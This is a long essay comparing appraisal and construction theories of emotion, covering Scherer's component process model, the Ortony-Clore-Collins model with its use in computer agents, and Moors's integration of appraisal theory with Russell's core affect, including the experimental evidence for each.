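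The timing of brain signals supports the predicted order. Brosch cites recordings by Grandjean and Scherer in which signs of novelty and pleasantness appeared around 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, and signs of goal congruence after 400 to 450. But Bonard cites an estimate from the same two researchers that all the main checks are complete within 250 milliseconds, so the order is better supported than any particular timing.

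Appraisals affect the face in a similar order. In two gambling experiments by Kornelia Gentsch, Didier Grandjean and Scherer, published in 2015, winning or losing began to affect people's facial muscles after about 600 milliseconds, and their power began to affect those muscles after about 800. In Scherer's terms, an implication check affected the face before a coping check did. The results for control were inconclusive.

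None of this shows that the later checks depend on the earlier ones. Whether a picture is new is easier to work out than whether it helps or hinders a goal, so the brain would detect novelty first even if it handled the two questions separately. To test for dependence, an experimenter could make novelty harder to judge, for instance by blurring the pictures so that people need longer to tell whether they have seen them before. If the response to goal congruence then also came later, even though the information about the goal was just as clear, that would be evidence for a real sequence. If it came at the usual time, the order would be due to the difference in difficulty.

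There is also the matter of how reliably the checks show up at all. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* used the recordings of the pictures and the gambling to train a computer program on some of the participants, and then asked whether it could tell, from the signals of *other* participants, which version of the event they had experienced. For novelty, it was right 83.5 percent of the time when it received averages of 20 trials from the whole scalp, and 64.5 percent of the time on single trials. Guessing would give 50 percent. For power, it reached 70.6 percent at best, using four electrodes and the average of all of a person's trials. (With so few averages to test on, anything below about 61 percent could have been luck.)

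The other results were poor. The program's accuracy was less than two percentage points above chance for goal conduciveness, which is roughly what other theorists call goal congruence, and about one point above chance for intrinsic pleasantness. It couldn't detect control from the brain signals, or any of the five criteria from the face.

The failure with faces is compatible with the effects that Gentsch and colleagues found, because a small average shift across a group can be real and still be useless for classifying a new person. But the failure limits the conclusions those effects can support. Novelty, the criterion the program detected best, is the least emotional, since brains respond strongly to rare pictures whether or not anything is at stake. Because the program used features from the whole recording, its accuracy doesn't show which check came first.

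The results are also consistent with construction theory. Barrett could treat an early response to a new picture as a prediction error, which she would expect under her theory. Evidence for the order of the checks supports Scherer more strongly against appraisal theorists who think the order doesn't matter than against Barrett.

### Weak coherence among the components

Synchronization is more distinctive of Scherer's model than the order of the checks, and the evidence for it is mixed. Iris Mauss, Robert Levenson and colleagues (2005) measured people's feelings, facial behavior and bodily responses second by second as they watched a film that amused and then saddened them. Feelings and facial behavior were closely related, but bodily responses were only modestly related to either. People who were more intensely amused showed a closer connection between face and body, as Scherer would predict,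 but people who were more intensely sad did not.

Rainer Reisenzein, Markus Studtmann and Gernot Horstmann (2013) reviewed laboratory experiments and found a close connection between amusement and smiling, but much weaker connections between other emotions and facial expressions. Only a minority of people who felt surprised or disgusted showed the facial expression traditionally associated with the emotion.

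Scherer has some good answers to the finding about faces. In his model, each evaluation affects the face separately, and two surprised people may differ in all their other evaluations, so he does not predict one face for surprise and another for disgust. His theory does predict that the components become coupled, but the pattern of coupling can differ between people, so averaging over people could hide the coupling.

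Reisenzein and colleagues considered whether facial expressions were missing because laboratory emotions are too weak for synchronization or because participants hide them, and thought neither explanation sufficient. Appealing to weak emotion also risks circularity. In a table whose entries he calls illustrative, Scherer lists synchronization as medium to strong for emotions, weak for moods, and absent for attitudes and personality traits. If synchronization helps to define an emotion, a defender of the model can dismiss every case of weak coupling as a weak emotion or no emotion.

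To avoid this, a researcher would have to identify emotional episodes in some other way, such as by what happened to the person or what she reported, and then compare coupling during those episodes with coupling in the same person at other times. The relevant prediction is that coupling *rises*, and it could rise substantially without becoming strong. *Computational imaging during video game playing shows dynamic synchronization* applies a similar idea to brain networks. Judging by the evidence from feelings, faces and bodies, some components probably become coupled in some emotions, especially amusement. This is less than Scherer claims, but more than one would expect if the components were unrelated.

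Russell thinks the components are related. Emotion Researcher's *Feelings, and the Multicomponential Approach to Emotions* quotes a 2009 passage in which he includes "associations among the components" in what he means by psychological construction. He and Scherer therefore disagree about how strong the associations are and what explains them. Weak coherence favors Russell's view of their strength but doesn't settle what explains them, because even a modest association needs an explanation.

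### Two meanings of "emergent"

Scherer (2009) argues in *Emotions are emergent processes* that a model of emotion requires a dynamic computational architecture, one that represents how the components influence each other over time. An emotion is emergent in this sense if it forms as the process runs and is not contained in a ready-made program. Similarly, an audience's clapping can fall into a common rhythm, which consists only of people clapping but cannot be found by examining one person alone.

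The comparison with an audience is slightly too favorable to the model, because an audience can find its rhythm without a leader. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2005) describe synchronization as driven by appraisal, so appraisal mostly leads the other components, at least at the start.

Wundt's comparison of emotion with water illustrates a different sense of "emergent". Construction theorists such as Barrett use the word to mean that the ingredients together form a state with a new meaning and new functions. For example, bodily activation and a concept learned from past experience can together make up an instance of fear, although neither is frightening alone.

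Synchronization doesn't produce this kind of novelty. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen would not turn into water if all its molecules moved in step. A correlation among three signals is not a property of any one of them, but the same is true of the correlation between two people's walking speeds, which nobody would consider a new kind of thing.

Scherer comes closer to Wundt in a paper with Sander and colleagues, where they call consciousness an emergent quality of the integration of the components into feeling. If they mean that there is something it is like to have the integrated feeling, and that this is true of none of its parts, the case resembles that of water. But then the feeling is emergent in this sense, not the coupling of heart and brow, which at most leads to it.

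*Emotions as emergent properties* (2023) proposes something in between, in which an emotion, once formed, constrains its own parts through feedback loops. For instance, once the woman is frightened, she may see a parked van as a second threat, which keeps her heart racing. Scherer's model includes such feedback. A construction theorist could accept the same loop and say that the concept of fear keeps it going, so this sense of the word doesn't settle who is right either.

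The word is therefore a poor way to classify the theorists. It groups Scherer with Barrett and leaves out Russell, although Scherer is much closer to Russell on whether an emotional experience requires categorization.

### Scherer on the constructionists

Scherer uses the ambiguity of "construction" to argue for convergence. In his 2022 paper, he distinguishes building from a blueprint from piling up together, the sense of the Latin *construere*. He thinks Russell, and before him James Averill and George Mandler, meant piling up, which also happens in Scherer's own model as the results of the checks accumulate. He associates the blueprint with Barrett's conceptual act, in which an emotion concept turns a state of pleasure and arousal into an emotion, and he notes that most other theorists do not share this idea.

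Scherer compares his model with Russell's component by component. He likens Russell's idea that people perceive an event as pleasant or unpleasant to his own early check of intrinsic pleasantness. Russell's model also includes bodily reactions, expressions, actions and appraisal. Russell thinks people categorize their state by its resemblance to a prototype, much as Scherer thinks they match it to the typical profile of a word. One difference Scherer sees is the number of dimensions. Studies of emotion words in many languages by Johnny Fontaine, Scherer and others found that power and novelty are needed in addition to Russell's two dimensions, pleasure and activation. In several of the studies, power explained more of the variation than activation did. Scherer concedes that these studies concern the meaning of words, whereas core affect is supposed to be a raw feeling, and he doubts that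 the disagreement will prevent convergence.

He is probably right about that, but he passes over a bigger difference. He equates core affect with the feeling component, and at one point with the integrated feeling that comes from all the other components. For Russell, core affect is only one ingredient, and the woman had it before she heard anything. Scherer's integrated feeling, however, already includes her evaluation of the footsteps.

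In Scherer's diagram of the emotion process, the arrows between the boxes matter at least as much as the boxes. Scherer says all the theories could use the diagram as a common basis, although "the direction of the arrows will certainly be subject to further debate". The arrows from appraisal to the other components make his theory an appraisal theory. If Russell accepted the boxes but removed or faded most of those arrows, the diagram would represent his theory instead of Scherer's.

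Scherer treats Barrett's theory similarly. He quotes her account of how the brain creates concepts, infers the causes of sensory inputs and plans what to do about them, and says that, *apart from the last sentence*, it is close to what appraisal theorists assume. That sentence says that categorization with an emotion concept results in an instance of emotion. Nearly everyone agrees that brains make inferences and plan actions, so Scherer is excluding the claim that distinguishes Barrett's theory. His own summary of what all major theorists assume ends with feelings that a person *can* categorize and label, so it treats categorization as an optional last step, which Barrett rejects.

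Brosch instead distinguishes the theories by how a bodily change gets its meaning. In his view, appraisal theorists think the change is already informative because an evaluation of the situation caused it, while construction theorists think it has no specific cause and the person has to give it meaning. This may have been a reasonable description of construction theories in 2013, but it does not fit the predictive version of Barrett's theory, in which the change has a meaning from the start. The theories have moved closer together on this point since Brosch wrote.

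Scherer thinks that many of the remaining differences come from emphasis and terminology, and that theories with different emphases can complement each other. *Beyond Right and Wrong Fostering Connection in Emotion Theory Debates* (2025) makes the same case for basic emotion theories and Barrett's, on the grounds that they focus on different features and questions. This argument works where the questions are different. Scherer and Russell can learn from each other about how people come to name their feelings, and their theories have much in common. In both theories, episodes are built from components that also occur outside emotion, there are more emotional states than any language has words for, and a full episode can occur without a label. They differ on how strong the links among the components are and how much appraisal explains them, which researchers could measure. Scherer and Barrett,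 however, give opposite answers to the same question, whether the woman must categorize her state to have an emotion at all. Calling emotions "emergent" or "constructed" in both theories doesn't resolve that disagreement.

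## The Ortony, Clore and Collins model read as a construction theory

Scherer looks for common ground with the construction theorists but still holds that appraisal drives most of an emotion. Andrew Ortony and Gerald Clore go further and now present their own appraisal theory as a construction theory. They proposed it with Allan Collins in 1988 in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, which distinguishes emotions by how people understand their situation. Psychologists and programmers call it the OCC model, after the three authors' initials.

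### The tree of emotion types

In the OCC model, an emotion is a positive or negative reaction to an event, to something an agent does, or to an object. People judge events by their goals, meaning the states of the world they want. They judge actions by their standards, which are often but not always moral, and objects by their tastes, meaning their lasting likes and dislikes. ("Object" is very broad here and includes people.) Further distinctions divide these reactions into the 22 types of the 1988 version:

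| Reaction to | Judged by | Further distinction | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event (pleased or displeased) | Goals | It affects someone else | Happy-for, resentment, gloating, pity |
| | | It may happen to oneself | Hope, fear |
| | | It was in prospect and has now happened or failed to happen | Satisfaction, fears-confirmed, relief, disappointment |
| | | It affects oneself, whether or not one saw it coming | Joy, distress |
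| An action (approving or disapproving) | Standards | One's own | Pride, shame |
| | | Someone else's | Admiration, reproach |
| An action and a related event | Standards and goals | One's own action | Gratification, remorse |
| | | Someone else's action | Gratitude, anger |
| An object (liking or disliking) | Tastes | None | Love, hate |

The names in the last column are only labels. Russell warns that words such as "fear" and "anger" belong to a folk theory inherited from herders and farmers. Ortony and colleagues share the worry and suspect that much of what psychologists have learned about emotions is about people's *concepts* of emotions. So they prefer to speak of "a negative feeling about an envisaged undesirable event" and use "fear" as shorthand.

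The model's count of 22 emotion types isn't special either. In the 1988 preface, Ortony and colleagues call their stopping point somewhat arbitrary, and their 2022 second edition has 24 types. Hoey (2021), in *Lecture 6*, gives 26 for the Affective Reasoner, an early program based on the model. A theorist who believed that each emotion had its own mechanism in the brain could not add two types so casually.

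### Deriving fear and reproach

Fear can be derived in steps from the reaction of the woman in the street as she hears the footsteps. Her reaction is negative. She is reacting to an event, a possible attack, and is displeased because it would defeat her goal of getting home safely. The attack would happen to her. If she were at her window and saw a man attack someone else, her displeasure would count as pity. Finally, the attack has not happened yet, and fear in the model is displeasure at the prospect of an undesirable event. If the footsteps turn off into a side street, she will feel relief. If the man grabs her bag, she will have the emotion labelled "fears-confirmed" in the model, for which English has no ordinary word.

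How afraid she is depends on how undesirable the event would be and how likely she thinks it is. *Formalization of the Theory and Additional Issues* (2022), a chapter of the second edition, explains how a program could compute this. The variables determine an emotion potential, and an emotion emerges only if the potential exceeds a threshold, which varies with the context. Suppose she rates the attack at 0.8 for undesirability and 0.5 for likelihood, on scales from 0 to 1, and the potential is their product, 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3 she is slightly afraid, at an intensity of 0.1. On an evening when good news has raised her threshold to 0.5, she feels no fear, although she thinks exactly the same about the footsteps. (The numbers are invented, and the model does not require multiplication.)

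For reproach, suppose she turns round and sees the twelve-year-old boy, who is following her as a prank. She now attends to what he is *doing*. Scaring strangers in the dark violates her standards, so she finds the action blameworthy and disapproves of it. Her disapproval is reproach because the action is his. If she remembered playing the same prank as a girl, her disapproval of herself would be shame. Her reproach is stronger the more blameworthy she finds the prank and the less she would expect it from such a person, so she would probably reproach a grown neighbor more than the boy. She can feel reproach without suffering any harm. If she is also displeased about the fright he gave her, the disapproval and the displeasure together make anger.

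Neither derivation includes her pulse, her face or her urge to run. Ortony and colleagues leave these out because mild emotions often lack them. Uncomfortable warmth might distinguish intense anger from intense fear, but it may also come with embarrassment, and it is probably absent in mild irritation. Blaming someone for a harm differs from expecting a harm whether the emotion is mild or intense.

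### From eliciting conditions to emergence conditions

In *Psychological Construction in the OCC Model of Emotion*, Clore and Ortony (2013) say that the appraisals in the tree are aspects of situations that distinguish one emotion from another, not triggers. The derivations look like a list of what sets off each emotion, and many readers have taken them that way, but Clore and Ortony reject this reading both there and in a 2015 chapter.

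On their account, affect is a good or bad feeling that need not be about anything, and it becomes an emotion when the person's understanding of her situation gives it content. Negative affect focused on a possible bad event is fear, while the same affect focused on one's own blameworthy action is shame. This requires no mechanism dedicated to fear or to emotion in general. People use their goals, standards and tastes to evaluate everything, and Ortony and colleagues treat the question of why a person sees a situation one way rather than another as a problem for all of psychology. Clore and Ortony also hold that emotions emerge from emotional thoughts, feelings and expressions rather than causing them, contrary to a common assumption. On this view, the woman's fear emerges partly from her expectation of an attack and does not cause that expectation.

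Ortony and colleagues illustrate the importance of situations with research on cat owners, who seem to understand whether a meow means "I'm hungry" or "I want to go outside". The owners rely less on the sound than on whether the cat is standing by the food bowl or the door. The example supports the claim that people *recognize* states by their situations. It is weaker support for a claim about what the states are, because standing by the bowl doesn't make a cat hungry. Ortony and colleagues would answer that what matters for emotion is the person's own construal of the situation, which is in her mind as hunger is in the cat. But that leaves open what else her construal does there, besides distinguishing her fear from shame.

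The constructionist reading is also partly a revision of how Ortony and colleagues first described their model. In the 1988 preface, reprinted in the second edition, they promise the outlines of an account of how people make appraisals, and mention the "cognitive antecedents" of emotions and the processes involved in eliciting them. In the new preface, they replace the term "eliciting conditions" with "emergence conditions", because the old term suggests that emotions are things waiting for the right conditions. They now compare emotions to thoughts, which people construct, often unwittingly. Yet the model's tree of emotion types changed only by refinements and two added types, so it seems never to have depended on either reading.

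In *Appraisal theories*, on the website that holds the notes to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett calls theories of this sort "constructionist appraisal theories" because they do not need the dedicated detectors that she criticizes. But the OCC model fits badly with her own theory in one respect. Its authors say that people who are afraid *always* envisage something bad happening, which gives every instance of fear a common core of the kind that Barrett rejects in her chapter on misconceptions about construction theories. They could reply that they defined their types for scientific purposes, so the types need not match the everyday category of fear. That would remove the conflict, but the model and Barrett's theory would then be about different categories.

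Brosch complains that construction theorists describe appraisal theory selectively, sometimes through theorists who hold that appraisals trigger basic emotions and sometimes through the OCC model, which they then count as a construction theory. Most appraisal theorists hold neither view. If he is right, Clore and Ortony do agree with the construction theorists, but this is little evidence that Scherer or Moors does too.

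### An axiom that works as a definition

In the OCC model, an emotion requires a positive or negative evaluation. This could be a causal claim that evaluations produce emotions, or a definition of what counts as an emotion.

The model's treatment of surprise suggests that its axiom that emotions are positive or negative reactions is a definition. Surprise is on many lists of basic emotions, but the model does not count surprise in itself as an emotion, because people can be surprised by something they find neither good nor bad. No experiment on surprised people could refute the axiom, because anyone who showed no positive or negative reaction would not count as having an emotion.

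In the early 1980s, Robert Zajonc argued that feelings often come before cognition, partly because people prefer things they have seen more often even when they cannot remember seeing them. Lazarus disagreed, and the debate lasted for years. Ortony and colleagues think the participants should have distinguished affect from emotion. In their view, affect does not need an object, but an emotion must be about something and draw on some kind of knowledge, which can be unconscious. A vague preference is then either mere affect or a very simple case of liking an object, and neither counts against their theory.

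A definition can be useful without being testable, but it isn't an empirical finding. "People who are afraid always envisage something bad" is true by definition if "afraid" refers to the type in the tree. If the word has its everyday meaning, Russell's example of Alice, who fears a spider that she knows is harmless, is a possible counterexample. She may envisage the spider crawling up her arm, but if her fear is the only evidence that she does, the claim is again true by definition.

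The model does make other claims that could be false. After a soccer final, one side's supporters are elated and the other's are devastated by the same match. A researcher can ask people beforehand which team they support, so the prediction that their goals will determine their reactions isn't circular, though it is unsurprising. A bolder claim is that the focus of attention determines what affect becomes. The same positive affect reportedly feels like liking when a person attends to someone she is judging, and like confidence when she attends to the act of judging. If that is right, shifting her attention changes her experience, which is a causal claim about understanding and emotion regardless of what one calls the model's tree of emotion types.

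### Whether the model needs core affect

The affect in Clore and Ortony's account resembles Russell's core affect in that it need not be about anything. But Russell's account needs two dimensions, pleasure and activation, while the tree of emotion types needs only the difference between good and bad. In the 1988 model, arousal affects an emotion's intensity but not its type. Hope and fear differ in whether the prospect is welcome, and fear and reproach differ in what the person is reacting to. The derivations of these types do not depend on the existence of core affect.

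On the constructionist reading, affect becomes fear by acquiring content, so affect must be able to come from something other than the evaluation that supplies the content. Otherwise, when a woman hears footsteps and judges them to be bad news, that judgment would both produce her displeasure and determine what it is about, and an appraisal theorist would see nothing new in that.

An experimenter could test this by playing an unpleasant noise to half of the participants. Within each half, she would ask some people to think about an exam they might fail and others about a promise they had broken. Even without the noise, thinking about the exam would cause some fear, and thinking about the promise some shame. If the noise increased fear in the first case and shame in the second, that would support the idea that understanding shapes affect from an unrelated source. If the noise only made everyone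 more irritable, the displeasure in fear and shame would more likely come from the evaluations themselves.

### A structure without a process

Ortony and colleagues say that their theory describes cognitive structures, not processes, and that someone still has to work out the mechanisms that generate emotions. But construction theory is a theory of how emotions come about, so it is fair to ask how a model that leaves this open could belong to it.

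The tree is compatible with different accounts of how emotions are produced, including Scherer's sequence of checks, a remembered appraisal profile, and a brain that uses past experience to predict what will happen next. All of these accounts must allow a mind to represent the difference between what may happen and what has happened, because without this it could not have fear and sadness as the model defines them. This constraint applies to appraisal theories and construction theories alike, so it gives no reason to put the tree in either family. The second edition refers readers to Scherer and Moors, who are both appraisal theorists, for examples of the processes involved.

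Clore and Ortony are construction theorists because they also claim that affect turns into an emotion as it acquires content. This claim is about process, though only in outline. It needs its own evidence, because the tree's success in sorting emotions does not support it.

### The tree as a program

Programmers, meanwhile, have used the tree as a procedure for producing emotions in artificial agents, although two of the model's authors say it contains no such procedure. Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, set out to formalize the "emotion triggering process" and defined all but two of the 22 emotion types in a logic of what an agent believes and wants. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer likewise derived "emotion triggers" for agents that have beliefs, desires and intentions.

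There was some reason to read the model as an account of what triggers emotions, because Ortony, Clore and Collins used the term "eliciting conditions" until they replaced it. They had also wanted from the start to be precise enough for computer models, and a rule that yields fear once a potential exceeds a threshold looks very much like a trigger. According to Gratch and Marsella (2022), in *There and Back Again*, the model's specific rules for reasoning about emotions gave computer scientists a clear path to modeling emotion processes.

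But reasoning about an emotion is different from producing one. Readers of *Othello* can work out that Othello is jealous from what he believes about Desdemona and Cassio, and a program could use the tree to draw the same conclusion. If a programmer builds the rule into an artificial Othello, where it sets a "jealousy" variable that controls what he does next, the rule becomes a cause of his behavior. It still wouldn't explain jealousy in people. Similarly, a game designer could use a tide table to raise and lower the sea in a game, but the table wouldn't explain the tides in a real harbor.

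The programs add to the original claim by showing that the model's definitions are exact enough for a machine to apply, which can't be said of most theories of emotion. They also show how much the tree leaves out. Popescu, Broekens and Someren (2013) built GAMYGDALA, an emotion engine for video games based on the model. The game's developer gives each character goals and specifies how events bear on them, and the engine works out the emotions. This leaves the hardest part, seeing what an event means for someone, to the developer. The engine goes from goals and events to a named emotion without any undifferentiated affect in between, so it is closer to the 1988 wording than to the constructionist reading.

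## Moors's integration of appraisal theory with Russell's theory

Clore and Ortony kept their model and reinterpreted it as a construction theory. Moors wanted to combine dimensional appraisal theory with Russell's theory and was prepared to discard parts of both. She left Barrett's theory aside. In her 2017 paper on the project, Moors says that integrating two theories takes more than adding up their assumptions, because the result must not contain inconsistencies or redundancies.

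### What the two theories already share

Moors chose these theories because supporters of both are skeptical about the everyday concept of emotion. They try to explain emotional episodes and their components instead of emotions, without assuming that laypeople have grouped the episodes well.

The theories also agree that there are infinitely many kinds of episode and that words like "fear" and "anger" sort them poorly. A basic emotion theorist could accept this variety and still group irritation, anger and rage into one family, but Moors answers that such families are scientifically interesting only if something deeper, such as a dedicated mechanism, holds them together. She compares emotional episodes to colors, which physicists order by hue, value (lightness) and chroma (roughly, intensity). People can still sort colors into reds and greens, but physicists learn little from that grouping.

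So both theories place episodes in a space with several dimensions. Russell's are pleasure and activation, and perhaps dominance, the feeling of being in charge. Appraisal theorists use the appraisal criteria. Moors says in a footnote that the one set maps easily onto the other:

| Russell's dimension | Appraisal criteria |
|---|---|
| Activation | Goal relevance and expectedness |
| Pleasure | Goal congruence |
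| Dominance | Control |

The mapping loses information, including agency. Suppose the woman in the street reaches her door and finds that her bag is gone. Whether someone stole it or she left it on the bus, the loss matters to her, she didn't expect it, it hinders her and she can't undo it. Both cases therefore have the same position on Russell's dimensions, although she would be furious with the thief in the first and with herself in the second.

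The mapping also merges two appraisal criteria, goal relevance and unexpectedness, into the single dimension of activation. Suppose activation is the average of the two, each scored from 0 to 1. An exam result that a student has awaited for weeks might score 0.9 for goal relevance and 0.3 for unexpectedness, and a door slamming behind her might score 0.3 and 0.9. Both average 0.6, so the appraisals can't be recovered from the activation score. Studies of emotion words by Fontaine, Scherer and others found novelty to be a separate dimension, which suggests that the lost distinction matters to people.

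Russell doesn't claim that his dimensions describe everything about an episode, so none of this refutes him. A more serious problem is that core affect need not be about anything, whereas goal relevance is always an evaluation of something in particular. After a strong coffee, the woman is high on activation although nothing relevant or unexpected has happened. At best, the mapping works only when appraisals have produced her core affect, and the two theories disagree about how often that happens.

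### Water or air

Moors finds two disagreements between appraisal theory and Russell's theory. Russell doubts that the components of an emotional episode strongly cause one another, or that emotional episodes form a scientific set.

She explains the second disagreement by comparing water and air. People once knew water only as the clear, odorless liquid that fills rivers and falls from the sky. Chemists then found that samples of it share a structure, H2O, and could define water by that structure. People also once knew air only as the clear, odorless gas that fills the sky and our lungs. But it turned out to be a mixture of oxygen, nitrogen and other gases, so scientists stopped treating it as one substance and studied the gases separately. Russell thinks emotion is like air, in that its instances don't share a structure that could define it.

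Dimensional appraisal theorists hope that emotion is a category more like water, though their criteria for it come in degrees. In Moors's example, a person loses the soap in the shower. The loss hinders a goal, she wants to pick the soap up, blood flows to her hands, she reaches for it, and she experiences all this. Losing a friend involves the same kinds of component. Appraisal theorists consider it more emotional because more is at stake, the components are more synchronized, and the action tendency has more *control precedence*, Frijda's term for the priority it takes over whatever else the person wants to do.

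Queen Mary University of London's *Thomas Dixon responds to psychologist Agnes Moors on emotions* describes an earlier version of this dispute, in which eighteenth- and nineteenth-century philosophers debated whether emotions were more like chemical compounds or physical aggregates. Wundt's comparison of emotion with water belongs to that tradition, but he was illustrating emergence, while Moors is interested in the structure that all samples of water share. Barrett's position is roughly that emotion has emergent properties, as water does for Wundt, but that its instances share no common structure, as with air for Moors.

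### Adding a mechanism that compares actions

Moors follows Russell's advice to leave the components to researchers who study them outside emotion, so that she doesn't assume an answer to either question. For action tendencies and behavior, she turns to research on learning and action, which distinguishes two mechanisms.

In a *stimulus-driven* mechanism, features of the stimulus activate an action tendency through an existing link, as in a habit. In a *goal-directed* mechanism, the person compares the actions open to her. For each action, she considers how good its outcome would be (its value) and how likely the action is to bring that outcome about (its expectancy). The product of the two is the action's expected utility, and the action with the highest expected utility becomes her action tendency. This process need not be conscious.

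*The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach*, Moors's reply to critics of the 2017 paper, uses the example of an insult from a colleague. The insult conflicts with the goal of being respected at work, and this conflict produces a second goal, to reduce the discrepancy. The insulted person can act, for instance by shouting, joking or walking away. She can also give up on being respected at work, or decide that the insult was a desperate cry for attention. What she does depends on the utilities of these options. The result then becomes the starting point for another round.

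Moors argues that appraisal theories, including the dimensional kind, are stimulus-driven, even though appraisal takes the person's goals into account. Her reason is that the person appraises the *situation*, and the resulting values lead to an action tendency through fixed links. Appraisal theorists allow goal-directed processes to plan the details of the action or suppress it, but only after the emotional tendency has arisen. In Moors's theory, the goal-directed mechanism usually determines the tendency from the start. The stimulus-driven mechanism runs in parallel and determines the tendency only in special cases, for instance when there is too little time for even a simple comparison.

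The usual objection is that emotional behavior is too fast and too foolish to come from weighing outcomes. Moors replies that simple comparisons can be automatic, and that a highly valued goal can make up for a lack of time or attention. Foolish behavior often serves a goal the person would rather not admit to. Someone who starts a fight with her partner may damage the relationship but defend her status, which she values more at that moment.

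### The street fight

Moors gives one case in which the theories make different predictions. Two street fighters meet. One sees herself as the stronger, and the other notices an escape route. For both, the encounter is unexpected, hinders their goals and is caused by someone else. It is also easy to control, because each has a good way to deal with it.

Suppose that getting away unharmed is worth 10 to each of them. The expectancies below are invented.

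| | Fighting | Fleeing | Tendency in Moors's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fighter | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | Fight |
| Fighter with the escape route | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | Flee |

According to the appraisal hypothesis Moors has in mind, people tend to fight things that hinder them and are easy to control. Both fighters have the same appraisal profile, so both should have an initial tendency to fight. The one with the escape route might run a moment later, but only by overriding her first impulse.

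An appraisal theorist could add a criterion such as "to be fled from". Moors points out that no existing appraisal theory includes such a criterion, and that a theory that did would be hard to distinguish from hers, because appraisal would then evaluate actions as well as the situation.

But the prediction depends on what "control" means. Moors uses the word for everything a person could do about the situation, including running away. Phoebe Ellsworth and Scherer wrote in 2003 that people probably fight or flee depending on how they judge their own power against their opponent's. By that standard the weaker fighter should want to flee, as Moors also predicts. Moors regards dividing control into subtypes as a way of rescuing appraisal theory from mixed results. Such divisions can serve that purpose, but Ellsworth and Scherer made their proposal long before her example. A better test would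 compare two fighters, each as strong as her opponent, only one of whom has an open door behind her.

### The test with brain stimulation

Moors proposed testing her prediction by stimulating the brain, and she and six colleagues have since published the experiment in *The role of stimulus-driven versus goal-directed processes in fight and flight tendencies* (Moors, Fini and colleagues, 2019). Thirty students played a computer game in which they were street artists with 30 euros in a hat. One character gave them money and three tried to steal it. The first thief was fast but weak, so fighting him worked. The second was slow but strong, so players had to grab the hat and run to keep the money. The third was fast and strong, and nothing worked against him.

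Half of the students learned to press a key with the right index finger to fight and with the left to flee, and the other half learned the reverse. On some trials they chose an action, and on others they only watched. On the watching trials, a magnetic pulse stimulated the part of the brain that controls the hand 450 milliseconds after the character appeared. The more ready a finger is to move, the stronger its muscle's response to the pulse, so measuring that response should reveal a tendency to fight or flee before anyone acts on it.

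Students nearly always chose sensibly, fighting the weak thief and fleeing from the slow one 99 percent of the time each. Against the unbeatable thief, they fought in 32 percent of trials, fled in 28 percent and missed the deadline in 40 percent. These choices aren't evidence for one theory over the other, because appraisal theorists also expect people to act sensibly when they have a second to think.

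The muscle responses were supposed to decide, but they came out like this (on a scale where the average is about 1):

| | Fight finger | Flee finger |
|---|---|---|
| **Students who fought with the right hand** | | |
| Thief they could beat by fighting | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Thief they could escape by fleeing | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| **Students who fought with the left hand** | | |
| Thief they could beat by fighting | 0.96 | 1.02 |
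| Thief they could escape by fleeing | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The results fit Moors's prediction for the students who fought with the right hand, but the pattern was reversed for those who fought with the left. In both groups, the right hand responded more to the weak thief and the left hand more to the slow one, regardless of what each hand had been trained to do. A statistical test showed no sign that the training had affected the muscle responses.

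Moors and colleagues suggest that people naturally approach with the right hand and avoid with the left, and that a short training session couldn't override this tendency. If so, the results support the goal-directed account, but they acknowledge that this support depends on an assumption they made after seeing the data. The assumption is reasonable, since other research links approach to the right hand. Still, the evidence is weak because the prediction held only after they redefined the measure.

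The design has another weakness. Of the two thieves that students could defeat, the one they could escape was also the stronger, so an appraisal theorist who follows Ellsworth and Scherer would also expect a tendency to flee from him. Even if the training had worked perfectly, the result would have counted only against a theory in which overall control decides between fight and flight. The experiment needs repeating with thieves of equal strength.

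### How Moors settles the two disagreements

Moors sides with appraisal theory on the causal connections. She thinks research on behavior shows strong connections from information to action tendencies and from action tendencies to behavior. If one piece of information, such as low control, does not reliably lead to one tendency, that is because other information also matters. So she keeps the strong connections but widens the cognitive component to include values and expectancies of actions.

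Moors concedes more to Russell here than it seems. Over many walks home, the woman's sense of control and her urge to run might be only loosely related, because some streets have an open shop to run into and others don't. Russell would then be right about that link, but Moors would also be right if the woman's urge followed closely from what she expected running to achieve. Action can be strongly tied to *some* information while being only weakly tied to the familiar appraisal criteria.

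Moors finds less to resolve between the two theories about emotional experience. An evaluation or an urge already represents something, so it only has to become strong enough to enter consciousness. A racing heart represents nothing by itself, so a person first has to register it, either as a bodily sensation or under a label such as "fear". Appraisal theorists have concentrated on how evaluations and urges become conscious, while Russell has concentrated on core affect and labeling. Moors thinks neither theory rules out what the other emphasizes.

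Moors sides with Russell on the scientific set. She uses two tests that go back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A scientific definition meets the *similarity* test if it picks out roughly what people already meant by the word. It meets the *fruitfulness* test if scientists can generalize from some members of the set to the rest, which Moors thinks requires a shared mechanism or deep structure. "Diamond" is a more fruitful category than "jade" because all diamonds are the same mineral, while "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

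The appraisal theorists' criteria do well on similarity, since people probably call an episode more emotional when more is at stake. Moors thinks they fail on fruitfulness, because the same goal-directed mechanism serves both important and unimportant goals. She applies the same reasoning to Russell's emotional meta-experience. Only episodes that people call emotional include the experience of being afraid, but categorizing one's state as fear uses the same mechanism as categorizing it as something unemotional.

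Her argument assumes that a fruitful set must have its own mechanism, which is doubtful. High blood pressure differs from normal blood pressure only in degree and has no mechanism of its own, yet doctors generalize successfully about its effects on the heart and brain. Emotional episodes might also be a fruitful set if high stakes reliably changed memory, attention or judgment. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it would remain open even if there were a single mechanism for choosing actions.

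### Objections and replies

Eickers, Loaiza and Prinz, in *Embodiment, Context-Sensitivity, and Discrete Emotions*, called the theory a blend of its two sources, and according to Moors they also pointed to a large literature on the effects of particular emotions. In one experiment, people made to feel afraid behaved less generously than people made to feel guilty, although both feelings are unpleasant. In another, anger led to more risk-taking than disgust. Moors replies that a procedure for inducing guilt may also change people's appraisals, activate a cultural script for guilt, or make generosity more worthwhile to them, and that any of these could explain the effect. This reply is fair, but it also means that such experiments don't favor her own explanation. To test it, a researcher would have to measure what people expected to gain from being generous and see whether guilt still made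 a difference among people with equal expectations.

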